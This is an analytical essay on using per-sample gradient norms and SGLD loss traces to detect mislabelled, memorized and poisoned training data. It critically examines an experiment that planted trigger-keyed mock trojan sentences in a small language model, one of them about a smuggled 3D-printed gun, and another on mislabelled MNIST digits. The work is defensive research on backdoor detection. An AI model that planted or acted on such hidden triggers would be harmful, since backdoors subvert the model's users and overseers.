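# Per-sample gradients as detectors of out-of-distribution and memorized training examples, and where they fail

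## What a per-sample gradient is and what its size measures

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to every parameter, and each training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Training normally uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. A per-sample gradient is the gradient for one example, and it shows how that example alone would change the network.

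People compute per-sample gradients to protect private training data, choose which examples to train on, trace predictions back to the data behind them, and detect unusual examples. An example that conflicts with everything else the network has learned should produce a large gradient, so the gradient's length might help detect out-of-distribution, mislabelled or maliciously planted data. How well this works depends on what the length measures and which kind of unusual example we want to detect.

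### Definition and computation

The per-sample gradient is $g = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the loss on a single example with input $x$ and target $y$. The gradient norm $\lVert g \rVert$ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Computing the gradient requires a target, which is the label in image classification and the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a language model.

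A small step of size $\eta$ against $g$ lowers the example's own loss by about $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$, so the norm measures how much such a step can improve the network on that example. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proves a related bound for the effect on other examples. Removing an example from a training step shifts the rate of change of any other example's loss by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. A small norm therefore guarantees a small effect in that step, but a large norm doesn't guarantee a large effect because, as the paper points out, large gradients can cancel. The bound doesn't cover the example's effect on the network in earlier steps.

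Computing these gradients takes some care, because standard software adds up the examples in a batch before it returns anything. The obvious remedy is to run one backward pass (the computation that produces derivatives) per example, which is slow. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, found a shortcut for networks built from linear layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z = Wh$, and let $\delta = \partial \ell / \partial z$ be the error that the backward pass delivers to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the outer product $\delta h^\top$, as *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) spells out: its entry in row $k$ and column $l$ is just $\delta_k h_l$. The sum of squares factorizes, and

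$$\lVert \delta h^\top \rVert = \lVert \delta \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert .$$

An ordinary backward pass over the whole batch produces both vectors for every example. Squaring the product of their lengths at each layer, summing over the layers and taking the square root gives the size of that example's gradient. For $m$ examples and $n$ layers of width $p$, this adds on the order of $mnp$ operations, while a separate backward pass for each example would take on the order of $mnp^2$ in total.

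A language model applies the same matrix at each of $T$ positions in a text, so the matrix's gradient is a sum of $T$ outer products that can reinforce or cancel one another. The squared norm of this gradient is a sum over all pairs of positions, $\sum_{t,u} (h_t \cdot h_u)(\delta_t \cdot \delta_u)$, where $h_t$ is the matrix's input at position $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) credits this formula to Li and colleagues. The memory needed to compute it grows with the square of the text's length.

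Most recent work on reducing the compute and memory that per-sample gradients require comes from privacy research, where training methods cap each example's gradient norm to limit the influence of any single record. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact norm with an estimate from random projections onto about 32 dimensions, and reports memory savings of up to 40% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Most fast methods also assume that the squared norm is the sum of the squared norms for separate groups of parameters, as *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) observes. This assumption fails when a model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, because the two contributions to that matrix's gradient must be added before squaring. Other methods avoid most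 of the computation by calculating gradients for the last layer only, as in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). So "the gradient norm" in a given experiment may refer to the whole network or to one layer, and may be exact or estimated.

### Error multiplied by sensitivity

For the usual classification loss, the gradient splits into two factors with quite different meanings. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ scores, called logits, $f_1, \dots, f_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class $y$:

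$$\ell = -f_y + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

Differentiate with respect to one logit $f_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the labelled class and $0$ otherwise, and the second contributes $p_k$. Collecting the $K$ derivatives gives the vector $r = p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a one in the labelled position and zeros elsewhere. This is the residual, the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. (*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) works through the same steps for a single softmax layer.) The parameters affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule finishes the job:

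$$g = J^\top r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_\theta f_k ,$$

where $y_k$ is the target for class $k$ and $J$, the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter.

The norm of a per-sample gradient combines two factors, the residual and the Jacobian, into a single number. The residual is the error, and the Jacobian is the sensitivity, or how strongly the outputs for that input respond to changes in the parameters. The label appears only in the residual, so changing it doesn't affect the sensitivity, but an unusual input can change both.

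A small example shows how the gradient norm combines prediction error with the length of the feature vector. Suppose the feature vector entering the last layer has length 5, and the model predicts $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for three classes. If the label is class 1, the residual is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, with length 0.374, and the gradient norm for that layer is $5 \times 0.374 = 1.87$. If the label is class 3, the residual is $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$, with length 1.158, and the norm is 5.79. The norm is about three times as large when the label contradicts the prediction, which is what a detector of labelling errors needs. But an example labelled class 1 with the same prediction and a feature vector of length 15.5 would also score 5.79, so the norm alone cannot distinguish the two. Once training has moved the prediction for the class 3 example to $(0.001, 0.001, 0.998)$, its norm falls to 0.012 if the feature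 length is still 5.

The sensitivity factor sometimes hardly matters. Paul and colleagues, who studied which training images can be discarded, noted that if the gradients of the different logits are roughly perpendicular and of similar length across classes and examples, the norm is proportional to the length of the residual. Their experiments suggest that this becomes a good approximation within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Where it holds, a backward pass adds little information, since the residual is available from the prediction alone.

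Statisticians have for decades diagnosed regressions with two separate quantities, the residual and the leverage, which measures how far a point's own fitted value moves when its target moves. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) extends this separation to neural networks. It proves that a training example's influence, in the standard sense of how predictions respond to its weight in the loss, equals a response term multiplied by its residual (for softmax, a sum of such products over the classes). Influence is therefore zero for an example the model fits exactly, however strongly the predictions would respond to a change in its target.

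### Four kinds of example

An out-of-distribution example is unlike most of the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of difference. In covariate shift, the inputs look different, as when drawings of dogs replace photographs of dogs. In semantic shift, the examples belong to a new class that the model has no label for. Out-of-distribution examples may appear in the training set itself or among the inputs to a trained model.

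Mislabelled examples are simpler to define: the recorded target is wrong. The input may be perfectly ordinary.

Memorization needs more machinery. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed to be the first formal definition for labels. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

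where $h$ is now a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. In words: train many models with the example and many without it, varying the random seed, and compare how often each group gets it right. If 98% of the first group and 10% of the second do, the score is 0.88. Feldman suggested calling a label memorized above some fixed value such as 0.5.

This leave-one-out score describes a training procedure and a dataset, whereas a gradient describes one network at one moment. Even in linear regression, two points with the same gradient norm can have very different leave-one-out scores. Geertsema and Geertsema quote a textbook formula by Cook and Weisberg from 1982, under which deleting a point with leverage $a$ and residual $r$ moves the prediction at that point by $ar/(1-a)$. Suppose two points both have a residual of 0.02 and inputs of equal length, which gives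 them the same gradient norm. If the first has leverage 0.98, deleting it moves its prediction by 0.98. If the second has leverage 0.02, deleting it moves its prediction by only 0.0004. The first point's prediction depends almost entirely on its own label, while the second's depends mostly on the other training points.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that measuring the leave-one-out score directly, with reasonable precision, would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained on random subsets containing 70% of the data, so that every run informs the estimate for every example, and used 2,000 runs for the image collection ImageNet. About 32% of its training examples scored 0.3 or higher, and these were a mixture of atypical images, outliers and labelling errors. To reduce computation, they also tried retraining only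 the last layer of a network already trained on all the data, but this failed completely to find memorized examples. That result is some reason for caution about last-layer gradients, although the experiment did not test them.

Because identifying memorized examples directly takes a lot of computation, many experimenters use deliberately mislabelled examples as a stand-in. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that a model can only predict a randomly assigned wrong label by memorizing it. Mislabelled examples are a valid but limited stand-in, because they cover only the kind of memorized example that is easiest to recognize, one whose label conflicts with its content. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, planted wrong labels in some training sets and images from a different distribution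 in others. Networks could fit both kinds, and those with batch normalization (a common rescaling of a network's internal signals) fitted the out-of-distribution images perfectly.

Besides label memorization, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists counterfactual memorization and, for language models, exact memorization. Which examples count as memorized depends on the definition. The survey *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) reports that tests of whether a model can reproduce a text are more likely to count frequently repeated texts as memorized, while leave-one-out scores tend to fall with repetition. It also warns that gradient norms are not direct proxies for memorization. A high norm usually indicates a difficult example, but a blurry photograph can be difficult without having much influence on the model's prediction for it.

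Poisoned examples are those an attacker inserts into the training data to plant a trojan, or backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. An example counts as poisoned because of its origin and purpose, and the attacker has good reason to make it look normal.

The four categories overlap without coinciding:

| Example | Out-of-distribution | Mislabelled | Memorized (leave-one-out) | Poisoned |
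|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 7 with the label "2"; the trained model answers "2" | no | yes | yes | no |
| The same image; the trained model still answers "7" | no | yes | no | no |
| The only photograph of a rare dog breed, correctly labelled and fitted | arguably | no | yes | no |
| A chest X-ray given to a digit classifier after training | yes | has no label | no | no |
| One of 200 near-identical sentences that teach a trigger | depends on the trigger | depends on the attack | no | yes |

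Feldman's analysis explains the second row. When a dataset has many similar, correctly labelled examples, a learner can infer the right answer from them and need not memorize the wrong one. The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that trojans are a kind of memorization. If one of the 200 sentences is removed, the model still learns the behaviour from the other 199, so each sentence scores near zero on Feldman's definition even though the model has learned what the attacker wanted.

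### How to grade a detector

A detector assigns each example a score and flags those beyond some threshold; in what follows the anomalous examples count as the positives.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous example scores above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of anomalous examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of normal examples it flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are anomalous. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

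*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes AUROC as the common choice in out-of-distribution benchmarks because it needs no threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also reports the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which shows performance at one threshold. Unlike these two metrics, precision depends on how rare the anomalies are, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still have low precision. For example, if 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, a detector that catches 95 of them and flags 5% of the normal examples raises 495 false alarms, so its precision is 16% and its F1 is 0.28.

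### The claim under test

*Interpreting Complexity*, a 2025 post, proposes the loss trace as an alternative to the gradient norm. A loss trace records how one example's loss changes as small random steps move the parameters away from their trained values. According to the post, per-sample gradients can also be effective against trojans with obvious out-of-distribution patterns, but loss traces should work better on subtler forms of memorization. The post also argues that traces keep working at convergence, when gradients approach zero.

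The factorization makes the second half of that claim plausible, since the gradient vanishes when the residual does, whatever the sensitivity. It does not establish that a trace captures what the gradient has lost, or that a score that takes less compute, such as the plain loss, would do worse. The claim depends on which of the four kinds of example the experimenters were looking for and how far training had gone when they computed the scores, and the seven relevant experimental settings differ in both.

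## Trojan sentences in a model of children's stories

The evidence for the claim about trojans is a small experiment that Maxwell Adam, an undergraduate at the University of Melbourne, describes in an appendix to *Interpreting Complexity*. Adam fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-Neo, an openly available language model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, mixing in several out-of-place sentences and continuing until the model had memorized them. The stories are so repetitive that a model can learn most of them as general patterns, so the planted sentences should be among the few texts it has to learn individually.

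Each planted sentence opens with an alliterative, oddly capitalized trigger, such as "Lilly looked at the Lake and Laughed Loudly", and continues with something no children's story would contain. The post prints four of them. One repeats the nonsense word "RASP" ten times. Another continues in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and this part decodes to a sentence about a plan to rob a cookie factory. A third continues with the binary character codes for the beginning of the same base64 string. The last describes in plain English how to make a 3D-printed gun and get it through airport security.

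Adam calls these sentences mock trojans, but they could equally be called memorized texts. Each trigger has one fixed completion, and the detector scores the two together. An attacker's backdoor could instead use one trigger to produce many outputs that never appeared word for word in training.

### The local learning coefficient

Adam's score adapts the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set to keep the loss low. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

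Take trained parameters $\theta^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ that governs how this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ does. In the simplest case,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

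With a single parameter $w$ and loss $w^2$, the values of $w$ with loss below $\epsilon$ form an interval whose width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $w^4$, the width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 10,000 narrows the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A flatter minimum therefore has a lower LLC, and for small $\epsilon$ the parameter can move further from it before the loss reaches $\epsilon$.

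Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises, on average, at randomly chosen parameters near the trained ones:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta^* \big( \mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\theta^*) \big), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n$ is the average training loss.

### Random steps near the trained parameters

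The nearby parameters come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which alternates between lowering the loss and adding noise. Starting from $\theta_0 = \theta^*$, each step computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\left( \frac{n\beta}{m} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x_i) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*) \right) + \sqrt{\eta}\; \xi_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ training examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss. The term with $\gamma$ acts like a spring that pulls them back towards their trained values. The noise keeps them moving, and $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature, sets how strongly the gradient resists it. At a high temperature the parameters can wander into regions of higher loss.

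To study single examples, Adam only had to record more during this process. After every step, the current parameters produce a loss for each example of interest. The loss trace is the sequence of changes from the starting loss:

$$\tau_t(x) = \ell(\theta_t; x) - \ell(\theta_0; x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, S.$$

The per-sample LLC, or pLLC, is the average of that sequence multiplied by the size of the dataset:

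$$\mathrm{pLLC}(x) = n\big( \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x)] - \ell(\theta^*; x) \big) \approx \frac{n}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \tau_t(x).$$

Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ and an example starts with a loss of 0.5. Over five steps its loss is 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. The trace is $(0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, its average is 0.3, and the pLLC is 300. Another example with the same starting loss and the trace $(0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ would have a pLLC of 100. Averaging the pLLC over the whole training set and dividing by $\log n$ recovers the LLC estimate.

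Adam expected memorized examples to have the highest pLLC because memorization should depend on very specific parameter settings. The sampler also does little to preserve those settings. Its gradient term keeps the average loss low, but a mechanism used for only one of $n$ examples affects that average by an amount on the order of $1/n$. Random steps can therefore destroy such a mechanism while barely raising the average loss, whereas damage to a mechanism that thousands of stories share would raise the loss enough for the gradient term to correct it. If an attacker repeats a planted sentence many times, the sentence contributes more to the average loss, so the sampler preserves its mechanism better and its pLLC should fall.

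Traces take far more computation than gradient norms. A 1,000-step trace requires evaluating every example 1,000 times, plus the sampler's own updates, while a gradient norm requires one forward and one backward pass per example. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), which uses the same sampling method, reports three hours of computation on four A100 GPUs for 10,000 photographs and an image classifier from 2014.

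### Scores for eleven texts

The post lists the pLLC and starting loss of four trojans and seven ordinary stories:

| Text | pLLC | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan: "RASP" repeated | 363.9 | 5.41 |
| Trojan: base64 string | 322.8 | 10.12 |
| Trojan: binary string | 317.8 | 7.33 |
| Trojan: sentence about a weapon | 269.9 | 4.94 |
| Story: bubbles in the sky | 217.1 | 5.77 |
| Story: two friends find a tent | 196.9 | 5.91 |
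| Story: yoga with mother | 178.2 | 5.08 |
| Story: a lost telephone | 174.5 | 6.44 |
| Story: a favourite blanket | 171.4 | 4.30 |
| Story: a shiny key | 169.6 | 4.92 |
| Story: a trip to the park | 169.5 | 5.47 |

Every trojan has a higher pLLC than every story, so the AUROC on these eleven texts is 1. The starting losses overlap, ranging from 4.9 to 10.1 for the trojans and from 4.3 to 6.4 for the stories. A trojan has the higher loss in 19 of the 28 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. Adam concludes that the pLLC detects the fragility of memorized text, whereas the loss only shows which texts are difficult.

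If the pLLC were unrelated to whether a text was planted, the four trojans would take the top four places about once in 330 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But seven stories are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. If a third of all ordinary stories scored above the weapon sentence, a random sample of seven would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. If only 1% did, the sample would contain none of them 93% of the time, but a search through a million stories would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

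The weapon sentence is also the most informative of the four trojans, because it uses ordinary English words and most resembles the subtle memorization that traces are supposed to detect. It has the lowest pLLC of the four, 53 points above the highest-scoring story, while the other three are at least 100 points above that story. The signal seems to weaken as the planted text becomes less strange, although one sentence isn't enough to establish a trend.

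The strangeness of the trojans could also explain the whole result. All four are both memorized and unlike the stories, and the comparison includes no strange sentence that the model had never seen. If a new base64 string also had a high pLLC, that would show that the score responds to unfamiliar text whether or not the model has memorized it. Other experiments show that loss traces can differ for reasons unrelated to memorization. Adam and colleagues trained a small network to perfect accuracy on two kinds of modular arithmetic. A single axis, computed from the loss increases under SGLD, separated addition problems from division problems with an AUROC of 0.931. An unusual trace may therefore mean only that the network processes an input differently from most other inputs.

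Adam describes the results as a clear threshold, with trojans above 250 and ordinary stories below 220. These numbers come from one model and one set of sampler settings. The pLLC includes the factor $n$, so it isn't in units of loss, and it changes with the temperature, as Adam's other experiments show. Adam and colleagues warn that results from this kind of sampling depend especially on the strength of the spring term. Lau and colleagues, who could not check their estimates for an image network against a known true value, recommend comparing LLCs only between models that share a context. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the LLC of trained networks rose in proportion to their width even though every width eventually learned the task. Accuracy also depends on the sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several on linear networks with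 known LLCs, and those that adapt their step sizes were more accurate than the basic method. Anyone using the pLLC on another model would have to find a new threshold, which requires examples known to be normal.

### Detection without labels

Adam also used an Isolation Forest to look for the trojans without specifying which texts were normal. This algorithm builds many decision trees by splitting the data at random. Unusual points are easier to separate from the rest, so a point that ends up alone after only a few splits receives a high anomaly score.

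The forest received whole traces, each divided by its Euclidean length. This removed the overall size of the loss increase, which largely determines the pLLC, so the forest could use only the trace's shape. For example, a loss that rises early and stays high has a different normalized trace from one that stays near zero with occasional spikes, even if both have the same average.

The trojans' anomaly score peaked around 100 steps of SGLD, and the gap between trojans and ordinary texts persisted for the rest of the run. This is some evidence that the traces contain information beyond their averages. The post gives no recall or false positive rate for the forest, so its practical accuracy is unknown.

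The early peak is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method. The formula for the LLC assumes that the sampler has settled into a stable distribution, and researchers usually discard the steps before that point. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, discards the first 2,500 of the 4,000 steps in each run. At step 100 the parameters may still be drifting away from their trained values. A commenter on the post raised a related objection, that the order of the steps carries no information once the sampler has settled, so treating the trace as an ordered list mixes two kinds of behaviour. Part of the reply was that a trace is meant to be compared with other traces from the same run, which are computed with the same parameters at each step. Adam added that the method may work so well partly because SGLD is imperfect, with successive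 steps showing how each input behaves over a range of temperatures. If so, the detector's success depends partly on the path the sampler takes, and the LLC formula doesn't fully explain it.

### Why gradients should catch these trojans too

Adam concedes that per-sample gradients can also catch these obviously out-of-distribution trojans but gives no gradient scores to support this. The claim is plausible because the gradient factors into residual and sensitivity.

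In a language model, each position in the text has its own residual. If the model gives the correct word in a story a probability of 60%, the length of the residual is between 0.40 and 0.57, depending on how the remaining 40% is spread. If the model gives 90% to an ordinary story word but the text continues with a fragment of base64, the length is about 1.35. The model should make many such confident errors on the planted strings until it has learned them.

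Gradient contributions from different positions can also reinforce each other when both their inputs and their errors are similar. Ten repetitions of "RASP" give the model nearly the same input and the same target each time. Ten identical contributions add up to a gradient ten times as long as one of them, while ten perpendicular contributions of the same size add up to a gradient only 3.2 times as long.

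Sensitivity is less predictable. Strings that never occur in children's stories may produce unusual internal signals, and larger signals mean larger gradients, but an unfamiliar input need not have this effect. The weapon sentence would be the best test. Its starting loss is lower than that of five of the seven stories, so its average error doesn't stand out, although a few badly predicted words could still produce a large gradient. Its gradient norm would have shown whether the least strange of the four trojans is already hard to detect from gradients.

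Successful memorization could even reverse the ranking. Many different words could come next in an ordinary story, so its residuals never fall to zero, whereas a memorized text has almost no residual. In a fully trained model, a detector that flags large gradients would therefore rank memorized sentences below ordinary ones, but a detector that flags unusually small gradients might find them.

### The case for traces on subtler memorization

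Adam gives four reasons to expect the pLLC and its traces to do better when the planted text is less obvious. None of them comes with a direct comparison, so they have to be judged mostly as arguments.

One is that a trace follows the degradation of the loss across a region of parameter space, while a gradient describes a single point. How much this adds can be seen from a second-order expansion. If the parameters have moved by $\Delta_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$, then

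$$\tau_t(x) \approx g^\top \Delta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta_t^\top H_x\, \Delta_t ,$$

where $g$ is the example's gradient and $H_x$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. Over the first few steps, when the movement is mostly accumulated noise, each parameter has shifted by a random amount with variance $\eta t$. The gradient term then averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt{\eta t}\,\lVert g \rVert$. The Hessian term averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta t$ times the sum of the second derivatives along the individual parameters. An example with a large gradient therefore has an erratic early trace, and an example with high curvature has a rising one.

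So a trace's signal includes the gradient norm. It also includes curvature and, later, the effect of moves too large for the expansion to describe. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which reports much larger tests of traces on backdoored models, observes that anomalous inputs tend to have inflated loss variance under such perturbations. Large gradients and high curvature could both cause this. When texts are predicted as badly as Adam's eleven were, the gradient alone may reveal much of what the traces detected.

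Adam also argues that the pLLC is a continuous, interpretable measure that correlates with how intensely the model has memorized something. The TinyStories experiment can't support this, because it labels each text only as a trojan or not. One could test the claim by planting the same sentence once, ten times and a hundred times, measuring how reliably the model completes it, and checking whether the pLLC correlates with that reliability. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the sampler tends to protect frequent examples. The gradient norm is also continuous, so continuity alone doesn't give the pLLC an advantage over it.

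Another reason is that the full trace contains diagnostic information that a summary number lacks, which the Isolation Forest result supports. But the gradient norm is also a summary, and a compressed version of the full gradient could be given to an Isolation Forest too. Comparing a full trace with only the norm of a gradient therefore favours the trace. When a reader suggested recording gradients instead of losses along the SGLD path, Adam answered that many quantities could replace the loss and that most would be roughly equivalent.

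The remaining reason, that the pLLC should stay effective when gradients approach zero, matters most for the claim about convergence. This experiment didn't test it, because the starting losses were too high for the residuals to be near zero. If the losses are ordinary averages per token, a loss of 4.94 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7% (a geometric mean over the text). The base64 trojan's loss of 10.1 is only slightly better than the 10.8 that GPT-Neo would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens.

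These figures are also difficult to reconcile with the statement that the model had memorized the sentences. If they were totals over each text, they would fit the trojans better, but the model would then be assigning around 90% probability to each word of the ordinary stories, which is far too high for text it hasn't memorized. In any case, the LLC estimate assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the loss, and the printed losses don't show that it was.

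Nor does a vanishing gradient guarantee that the trace keeps its signal. For the cross-entropy loss, the Hessian of one example is

$$H_x = J^\top \big( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top \big) J + \sum_k r_k \nabla^2_\theta f_k ,$$

with the Jacobian $J$, probabilities $p$, residual $r$ and logits $f_k$ of the previous section. If the model gives probability $1 - \delta$ to the correct answer, both terms shrink in proportion to $\delta$ as $\delta$ becomes small, just as the residual does. Very close to a perfect fit, then, an example's curvature fades along with its gradient. A trace can still reveal a memorized example there, but only if SGLD moves the parameters far enough to spoil the prediction. Adam's experiment on mislabelled digits comes closer to those conditions, because the network had fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly before sampling began.

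## Mislabelled digits after training has converged

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and recognizing them is one of the easiest standard tasks in machine learning. *Interpreting Complexity* describes an MNIST classifier with two layers, 256 hidden units and ReLU activations (a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero). Adam gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which the network could only learn by memorizing them, and trained the network until convergence. It then reproduced the wrong labels almost perfectly and was almost perfectly accurate on a separate test set of ordinary digits.

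This experiment fits the claim about convergence much better than the children's stories experiment does. The planted examples look like any other digits, so a detector cannot rely on strange inputs to find them. Their losses were also already low when sampling began.

### Results on the digits

The mislabelled digits had significantly higher pLLCs than the correctly labelled ones, meaning that their losses rose more on average during SGLD. Before the first sampling step, both groups had roughly equal, low losses, so the trained network's loss alone would have been a poor detector here. After a couple of steps, the mislabelled digits had higher losses, and both groups later settled at steady values.

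Adam also fitted a linear model to the whole traces, which identified mislabelled digits with an accuracy above 0.95 and a precision of 0.96. The post doesn't report the recall or the share of digits that were mislabelled, and how good the result is depends on that share. If half were mislabelled, an accuracy of 0.95 and a precision of 0.96 would imply a recall of about 94%. If only one in ten were, as in the training set, the implied recall would be about 52%, and a detector that called every digit normal would already reach 90% accuracy. The linear model also had to be trained on digits known to be mislabelled, which someone cleaning a real dataset may not have.

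The mislabelled digits also formed their own cluster without such supervision, when Adam plotted the traces with t-SNE, which places similar data points close together on a plane. The normal digits in this plot came from the test set, so some of the separation might reflect whether the network had trained on an image. The pLLC comparison avoids this problem because both of its groups come from the training set.

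On a version of MNIST without planted errors, the digits with the highest pLLCs were mostly misshapen or ambiguous, and those with the lowest were simple and generic. Adam found no correlation between the pLLC and the starting loss, which is some evidence that the pLLC measures more than difficulty. However, nobody retrained the network to check which of the odd-looking digits it had memorized.

Collecting 1,000-step traces for 3,000 digits took about 30 seconds on an ordinary MacBook, so the extra computation hardly matters at this scale. According to the post, per-sample gradients are an alternative that takes less computation but does poorly at identifying simple examples. The post gives no gradient scores for the digits.

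A cluster of traces can reflect the labels alone, without any learned mechanism. In an untrained network, the traces cluster tightly by label, whatever the images look like. Adam's tentative explanation is that the random noise in each SGLD step raises some logits and lowers others, so the losses of all examples with the same label rise and fall together. But the mislabelled digits separated from these label clusters only as training progressed, which suggests that their separation depends on something the network learned.

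At high sampler temperatures, the normalized traces of mislabelled and normal digits look similar. At lower temperatures, the mislabelled digits' losses become more uniform from step to step, while those of normal digits become sparse and spiky. Adam suggests that lowering the temperature lets the noise destroy mechanisms that more of the data depends on. The patterns may be real, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the post's own definition of temperature, under which a low temperature keeps the sampler closer to the trained parameters.

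### Why the gradient norm fades

The gradient is $g = J^\top r$, with Jacobian $J$ and residual $r$. Suppose the network gives the labelled class a probability of $1 - \delta$. The other probabilities add up to $\delta$, so the residual has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$, and

$$\lVert g \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,\delta\, \lVert J \rVert,$$

where $\lVert J \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. If training reduces $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.0001, this bound falls by a factor of 5,000 even if the sensitivity stays the same. A digit that depends on a very fragile mechanism can have almost no gradient, simply because the mechanism currently works. Adam saw the opposite trend in the sampling results. At high temperatures, the LLC estimate for the mislabelled digits kept rising over the course of training, while the estimate for normal digits stayed level.

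A tiny gradient norm can still be informative, because a detector only needs to rank examples correctly. If all fitted digits had the same residual, the gradient norm would rank them by sensitivity, however small the numbers were. But fitted examples can have very different residuals. In a two-class problem, the margin is the score of the labelled class minus the score of the other class. A margin of 10 gives a residual of about 0.000045, and a margin of 15 gives one about 150 times smaller. Both predictions are practically perfect, yet the second example would need about 150 times the sensitivity to match the first one's gradient norm. So the norm works as a detector at convergence only if sensitivity varies enough to outweigh these differences in residuals.

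The mislabelled MNIST digits degraded faster than the normal ones. If both started with similar losses, there are two possible explanations. The mislabelled digits' outputs may have been more sensitive to the parameters. In that case their gradient norms should also have been larger on average, and a gradient detector might have worked on this network after all. Alternatively, SGLD may have damaged their mechanisms more, since it does little to preserve a mechanism that only one digit uses. In that case the gradient norms might not have differed much.

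The post argues that per-sample gradients probably wouldn't reveal a sharp rise in loss more than a couple of steps away. Computing the gradient norms of the same digits would have tested this directly.

### A narrow spike

To explain why memorization is fragile, Adam designs a small network by hand that should output a positive number at one memorized input $p$ and zero everywhere else. It uses two ReLU units with opposite output weights:

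$$M(x) = w\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - p + \epsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - p - \epsilon)\big].$$

The design contains a mistake. The output is zero up to $p - \epsilon$ and reaches $w\epsilon$ at $p$, as intended. But beyond $p + \epsilon$ both units are active, and the bracket equals $(x - p + \epsilon) - (x - p - \epsilon) = 2\epsilon$. The output therefore stays at $2w\epsilon$, twice the memorized value, instead of returning to zero as the post says.

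A third unit fixes this:

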